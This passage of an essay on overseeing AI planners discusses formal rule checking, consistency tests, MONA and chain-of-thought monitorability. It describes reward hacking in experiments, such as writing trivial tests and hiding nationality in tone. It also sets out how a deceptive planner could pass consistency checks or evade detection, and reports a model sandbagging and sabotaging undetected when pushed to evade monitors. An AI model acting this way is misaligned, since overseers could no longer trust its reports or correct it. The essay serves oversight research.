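The second rule requires approval for cutting a computer off from the network. CaMeL alone would detect a missing approval only when the plan reached the disconnection step, perhaps after hours of work. The model checker detects it before the plan starts and returns the sequence of steps that breaks the rule, which the planning model can use to repair the plan. To keep the map finite, the software treats every loop as one that could repeat any number of times, so it rejects some safe plans but doesn't miss violations that arise from repetition.

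These checks depend on what the terms in the rules refer to. The map records which tools the plan uses, so a ticket could count as closed once the plan uses the ticket-closing tool, even if nobody has dealt with the incident.

A second AI model could check the planner's work against requirements that no program can test. If the planner reliably produces useful plans and the second model reliably rejects harmful ones, the plans that get through will be useful and harmless. But this assumes the second model can recognize harm even when no single step reveals it. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) points out that some harmful tasks consist of parts that are each harmless, which makes it difficult to define the boundary of acceptable behavior.

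### Rules about consequences

A rule about payments needs only a record of payments. A rule that a factory plan must not injure anyone also needs an account of what the plan would cause. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to obtain guarantees about consequences from three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
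- **A safety specification** describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks safety specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which captures everything people might want in every situation. Level 3 consists of handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to define. Premise (3) amounts to the claim that nobody can write a level 7 specification for a planner. The limits on payments and files belong at level 3, where people can already write exact rules.

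Some level 3 rules would prevent very serious harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also note that a rule for a whole system can be easier to write than rules for its parts. For example, engineers can define a safe distance between a car and the objects around it, even if they can't define exactly which camera images show a pedestrian.

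Harm in general is much harder to define. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone can depend on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A rule against lying has similar problems. Song and colleagues observe that when researchers can't tell what a model believes, they have no working definition of its honesty.

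Designers often replace harm with something easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute can track harm well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it once a capable system optimizes for the substitute. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The world model can also be wrong. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan of n steps is safe according to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give this lower limit on the probability that the plan is safe in reality:

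(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, a plan with 100 steps is safe with probability at least 90%. For 1,000 steps the guarantee falls to 37%. An ε estimated from ordinary plans could also be too low for a dishonest planner, which might choose plans for which the model is wrong more often.

One objection to the proposal is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would be possible only in a world that someone can model well. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people could inspect such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a model of human behavior may have to give up some accuracy to remain understandable. They suggest allowing each person in the model a range of behaviors and proving that the plan is safe whichever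 ones occur, much as Moon and Varshney allow the AI to choose any action.

*The Singapore Consensus*, which came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, concludes that existing methods could not provide strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. It describes proofs about the code these systems write, or the software that contains them, as more promising. Moon and Varshney's later result is a proof of this kind, because it covers only the framework and not the model.

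### A planner that buys supplies

Suppose a company lets a planner buy equipment for a factory under three rules:

- Total spending must not exceed $1 million.
- Money may go only to suppliers on an approved list, which only managers can change.
- The company must be able to cancel every payment for 30 days.

A payment program keeps the approved list L and the total s spent so far. When the planner asks it to pay an amount a to supplier x, the program checks that:

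x is in L, a > 0, and s + a ≤ 1,000,000

If so, it pays the money into an account that holds it for 30 days before releasing it to the supplier. Otherwise it refuses.

The budget rule then holds for every possible planner. The total starts at zero. A refused request leaves it unchanged, and an accepted request raises it to s + a, which the program has just checked is at most $1 million, so no sequence of requests can take the total above that limit. This is a small version of Moon and Varshney's proof, and it also depends on every payment going through the program.

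Under that condition, the rules prevent overspending, payments to unapproved suppliers and payments the company can't reverse, and the company doesn't have to define what makes a purchase good.

Now suppose the factory needs 1,000 pumps. Supplier A charges $400 per pump, and supplier B charges $520 for one that is no better. The planner favors B and buys all the pumps there for $520,000, which is $120,000 more than the company needed to pay. The program allows the purchase because it is within the budget, B is on the list, and the company can cancel the payment. The rules also allow the planner to describe the required pump in a way that only B's product fits, or to leave A's offer out of its report to the managers.

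The rules do limit the damage. The planner can't waste more than $1 million, and because payments are reversible, managers who notice the problem within 30 days can get the money back. This gives people more time to use their judgment, but to notice the problem, someone still has to find A's offer and compare the pumps.

The company could require the planner to buy from the cheapest approved supplier. This would prevent the purchase from B, but it would also prevent an honest planner from choosing a $500 pump that lasts ten years over a $400 pump that lasts one. If the rule instead allowed prices up to 10% above the cheapest offer, the planner could pay at most $440 per pump, so favoritism could add at most $40,000 to the bill. The rule would still exclude the $500 pump.

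A price rule may be all the company needs for screws, since one box is much like another. Pumps vary more in quality, so a tighter rule prevents more good purchases along with more favoritism. To exclude only the favoritism, the company would have to write down exactly when a better product is worth a higher price. This is a smaller version of the difficulty in premise (3).

Favoritism also fails the first of Schneider's conditions. An honest planner might choose B for a good reason, such as faster delivery, so the purchase alone does not show favoritism. The planner favors B if it would have turned down the same offer from another supplier. That depends on what the planner would have done in a different run, and the payment program observes only the actual run.

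## Consistency tests and prescribed procedures

To find out whether the planner favors supplier B, the company can run it twice. In the first run, supplier A offers the $400 pump and supplier B the $520 pump. In the second, the company swaps the names. If the planner buys from B both times, it chose by name. This is favoritism unless the name carries relevant information, such as a record of late deliveries. The company can detect it without deciding which pump is better.

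This test compares the planner's answers with each other rather than with a correct answer. The company can also prescribe exactly how the planner must work without specifying what the plan must contain. Neither method needs a description of a good plan.

### Answers that cannot all be right

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed such tests for tasks where nobody knows the right answer, perhaps because the model is better at the task than any person. Each test has a condition P on the questions, which people can verify, and a condition Q that the correct answers must then meet. A model f is consistent if, for all questions x₁, x₂, …:

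P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For example, P could be that two questions ask about opposite events, and Q that the probabilities the model gives for them add up to 1. A single violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one. Passing any number of tests doesn't prove that the answers are right.

P and Q must be exact, so premise (2) still applies, but they describe only how answers must relate to one another. This is a partial specification, and it often fits on one line.

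The models that Fluri and colleagues tested are now old, but all of them failed in ways that people could recognize:

- **Chess.** Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring certain positions shouldn't affect who is winning, but in the worst examples it changed the program's estimate of a player's chances by up to 69%.
- **Forecasting.** GPT-4 gave probabilities for an event and its opposite that missed a total of 1 by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of pairs.
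- **Legal decisions.** GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but granted it when the researchers made the same suspect's criminal record worse.

Failures as large as the worst chess examples were rare, and a targeted search found up to nine times more of them than random sampling.

### Newer models and harder tests

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ten rules of probability. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed more than half of the tests on opposite events. Giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite was enough to fail.

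*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example of the guaranteed profit. A model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the range next to it, and 81.67% for the two ranges combined. A trader can buy a bet that pays $1 on each of the two ranges for 78.33 cents in total, and sell a bet that pays $1 on the combined range for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps 3.34 cents.

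Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked each question in a separate session. The guaranteed profit was about 100 times larger for the least consistent model than for the most consistent one. Randomness explains little of the inconsistency in the model they studied most closely, which gave identical answers to 95% of questions in all five runs. Irrelevant remarks did affect it, and it became much less consistent when the person asking added a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

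The best current models pass the simpler tests. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models a harder test that required inferring a hidden cause from records, such as which of three faults a pump has. The probability that the pump fails should equal the average of its failure probabilities under each fault, weighted by how likely each fault is. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Nearly all the models' answers passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of the three faults add up to 1.

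Potash knew the correct probabilities, so he could also compare inconsistency with error. In every model, the most inconsistent answers had two to five times the average error of the consistent ones. Part of this is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. The test is still useful when the planner is trying to be accurate, because the company can send a surveyor to check the inconsistent estimates first.

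### A consistent lie

Suppose a planner estimates the risk that a factory's floor will crack. Its honest opinion is that the ground is probably soft, with an 80% chance. It puts the risk of cracks at 50% on soft ground and 5% on firm ground, so the overall risk should be:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41

The company asks for each of these figures in a separate session. The table gives the answers of three planners with the same opinion.

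| Planner | Ground is soft | Cracks if soft | Cracks if firm | Cracks overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and accurate | 80% | 50% | 5% | 41% |
| Mistaken | 80% | 50% | 5% | 15% |
| Deceptive | 10% | 50% | 5% | 9.5% |

The mistaken planner's figures imply a risk of 41%, not 15%, so the company knows that at least one figure is wrong. The deceptive planner lied about the ground but did the arithmetic correctly. It gives the answers an honest planner would give if it thought the ground was probably firm, so they satisfy every rule of probability, however many questions the company adds. If the company accepts a risk of up to 10%, it will approve the plan.

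Forecasters can become consistent without becoming accurate. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of their tests. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of reconciling a model's conflicting forecasts. Having a language model reconcile them without special training removed every violation they measured but made the forecasts about 4% less accurate.

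Training a planner to pass consistency tests could therefore make the tests less informative. Paleka and colleagues found that correcting a model's forecasts to fit one rule did not reliably improve its consistency with other rules or its accuracy. Improving accuracy seems to help consistency more reliably. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports an experiment in which training on the outcomes of forecasts also reduced inconsistency, even though the training did not target it.

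Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might also expose lies. They assume, without testing it, that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This is plausible for a liar that has to invent an answer to each new question, especially if the company asks the questions in separate sessions or restores the planner's earlier state between them. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the inconsistencies almost disappeared, so separate sessions do make the test harder to pass. But every copy of a planner could stay consistent by following a short instruction such as "answer as if the ground were firm".

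A lie is harder to maintain when it has to fit facts the company already knows. A planner that falsely claims the ground is firm will struggle to explain why the warehouse next door has sunk ten centimeters. The company catches this lie because it knows about the warehouse, but a planner that knows which facts the company has could choose a lie that fits them.

Checking answers against the rules of probability is therefore much better at catching mistakes than at catching deception. Swapping the suppliers' names works better against a deceptive planner, because the planner sees only one version at a time and cannot match its answer to the one it gives for the other. The planner could still avoid detection if it recognized the test, or if it favored B through the technical requirements instead of the name. The company also has to suspect in advance that the name might matter.

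### Exact rules for how to work

A procedure can be exact even when the quality of the work is a matter of judgment. A company might impose rules such as these:

- **Forecast first.** The planner commits to its forecasts, such as the cost of the factory, before it sees the reviewers' evaluation.
- **Cite sources.** The planner gives a source for each factual claim and quotes the passage it relies on.
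- **One step at a time.** The planner submits each step for approval and may not begin the next one until a reviewer has accepted it.

A program can check that the planner has not changed a forecast, that a quoted passage appears in the source, and that someone approved step 3 before step 4 began. These rules form a protocol with blanks for the planner to fill in, so malicious-security techniques can enforce them against any planner. As with a firm's bid, the protocol can prevent the planner from changing an entry later but cannot ensure that the entry is true.

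Fixing the content still has some value. If a planner gives a 90% chance that a permit will arrive by May, the company can later score that forecast by squaring the error, which gives a penalty of 0.01 if the permit arrives on time and 0.81 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, these scores expose a planner that is regularly overconfident. But a deceptive planner could forecast honestly for years and give a false figure only when the plan is important.

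A citation rule similarly lets a person check whether a cited source supports the planner's claim, but it cannot make the planner mention an old drilling record.

### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

Approval of each step can also shape what a planner learns in training. An AI system trained on rewards that don't quite match what people want may find an unintended way to earn them, which researchers call reward hacking. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied multi-step hacks, in which each step looks acceptable but the steps together defeat the purpose of the task.

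Ordinary training encourages such hacks because it rewards each action for everything that follows from it. In simplified form, the system learns to choose the action aᵢ in situation sᵢ that maximizes:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here r is the immediate reward, and A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the outcome. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive at any step to influence later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval for the current step, if necessary by misleading them.

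They compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments:

1. **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then a program that had to pass them. It earned a reward if the tests were correct, even if they covered little. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. With MONA, its measured score was lower and its programs were better.
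2. **Reviewing loans.** A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.
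3. **Moving blocks.** In a simple grid world, a program earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the task once it saw a block go in. With a long enough planning horizon, the program learned to block the camera's view and push in two blocks. With MONA, it pushed in one.

In the language model experiments, both methods received the same feedback on each step, so the improvement came from how training used the feedback and did not require the overseer to recognize the hacks. But the experiments were small. The language model tasks had only two steps, and for the coding task the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

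A system trained with MONA will get less measured reward almost by definition, and it will probably miss good strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and only later recognized it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. The researchers wrote in 2025 that the systems of the time probably did not need MONA, and that their work was preparation for much more capable ones.

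MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognized each test and printed the expected answer. The size of a planner's steps therefore matters a great deal. A planner that submits the whole factory plan at once can hack in a single step by leaving out the weak ground, but if it submits the soil survey separately, a reviewer can ask about the ground before any design depends on it.

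The overseer must also avoid using results to decide what to approve. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model decided the loan after reading the rewritten application. The hidden signals returned because the copy also responded to the tone. A company that wants this protection has to reward its planner for plans that seem good beforehand, and give up some of what it could learn from how they turn out.

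MONA is also weaker than malicious security because it removes a reason to learn multi-step hacks but does not stop a planner that is already disposed to carry one out. Farquhar and colleagues say a model might still pursue hacks that its training did not directly encourage.

### Reasons the planner does not give

The main objection to supervising steps is that the steps shown may not be the reasoning that produced the plan. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that these chains are often unfaithful, meaning they misreport the processes inside the model.

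Researchers usually look for inconsistent behavior because they can't easily read the internal processes that produce a model's answers, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). For example, a model may give the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and justify each answer with a different argument. The paper found that models trained to reason at length before answering were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

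Later measurements found similar results. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarizes earlier work, including tests that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. Those tests covered only hints about which answer the user would like. The paper also describes research showing that a model can appear faithful but omit key factors from its reasoning. The omissions matter more for a planner, since every statement in its reasoning can be true while a weak reason for the plan is left out.

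In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, uses "monitorability" to mean the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehavior. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Forkast reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected.

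OpenAI adds that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary, unrelated text. It also found Astra better aligned overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But the adversarial tests matter most to a company worried about a dishonest planner, because they come closest to its situation.

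The problem may grow. Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique so far that people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

### Judging a plan on its stated grounds

One reply is that the planner's real reasoning doesn't matter if the plan comes with a justification, because the company can judge that instead. For example, a proof in Lean is valid even if the prover guessed it. Similarly, once a surveyor has confirmed the strength of the ground, anyone can check whether the foundation is the right size.

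Stated reasons can be useful even if nobody knows how faithful they are. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to reconcile GPT-5.1's conflicting forecasts by reading its reasons for each one. This made the forecasts 9.3% more accurate, compared with only 2.7% when the small model saw the forecasts without the reasons. Nobody had set up GPT-5.1 to mislead, so the result doesn't show how useful a dishonest planner's reasons would be.

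The loan experiment is a better test of the reply. The monitor could read everything the model wrote, and the decision depended only on the rewritten application. After ordinary training, the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. Each application described real features of the applicant's finances, and a reader who saw only one application could reasonably have accepted it. The decisions still depended on nationality, because the model had chosen which facts to present favorably.

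The reply therefore works when the grounds are complete enough to settle the question, as in the foundation calculation. It is much weaker when a reviewer must weigh considerations that the planner selected and phrased. Asking the planner to argue for each step might worsen this problem. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting a system explain its action before the overseer decides can make single-step hacks more likely.

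The researchers found the hidden signal by changing only the nationality on each application and running the model again. This is the same kind of test as swapping the suppliers' names, and it revealed the signal when reading the stated grounds did not. But the researchers already knew to change the nationality. A company that has never heard of the old drilling record would not know to run the planner with and without it.
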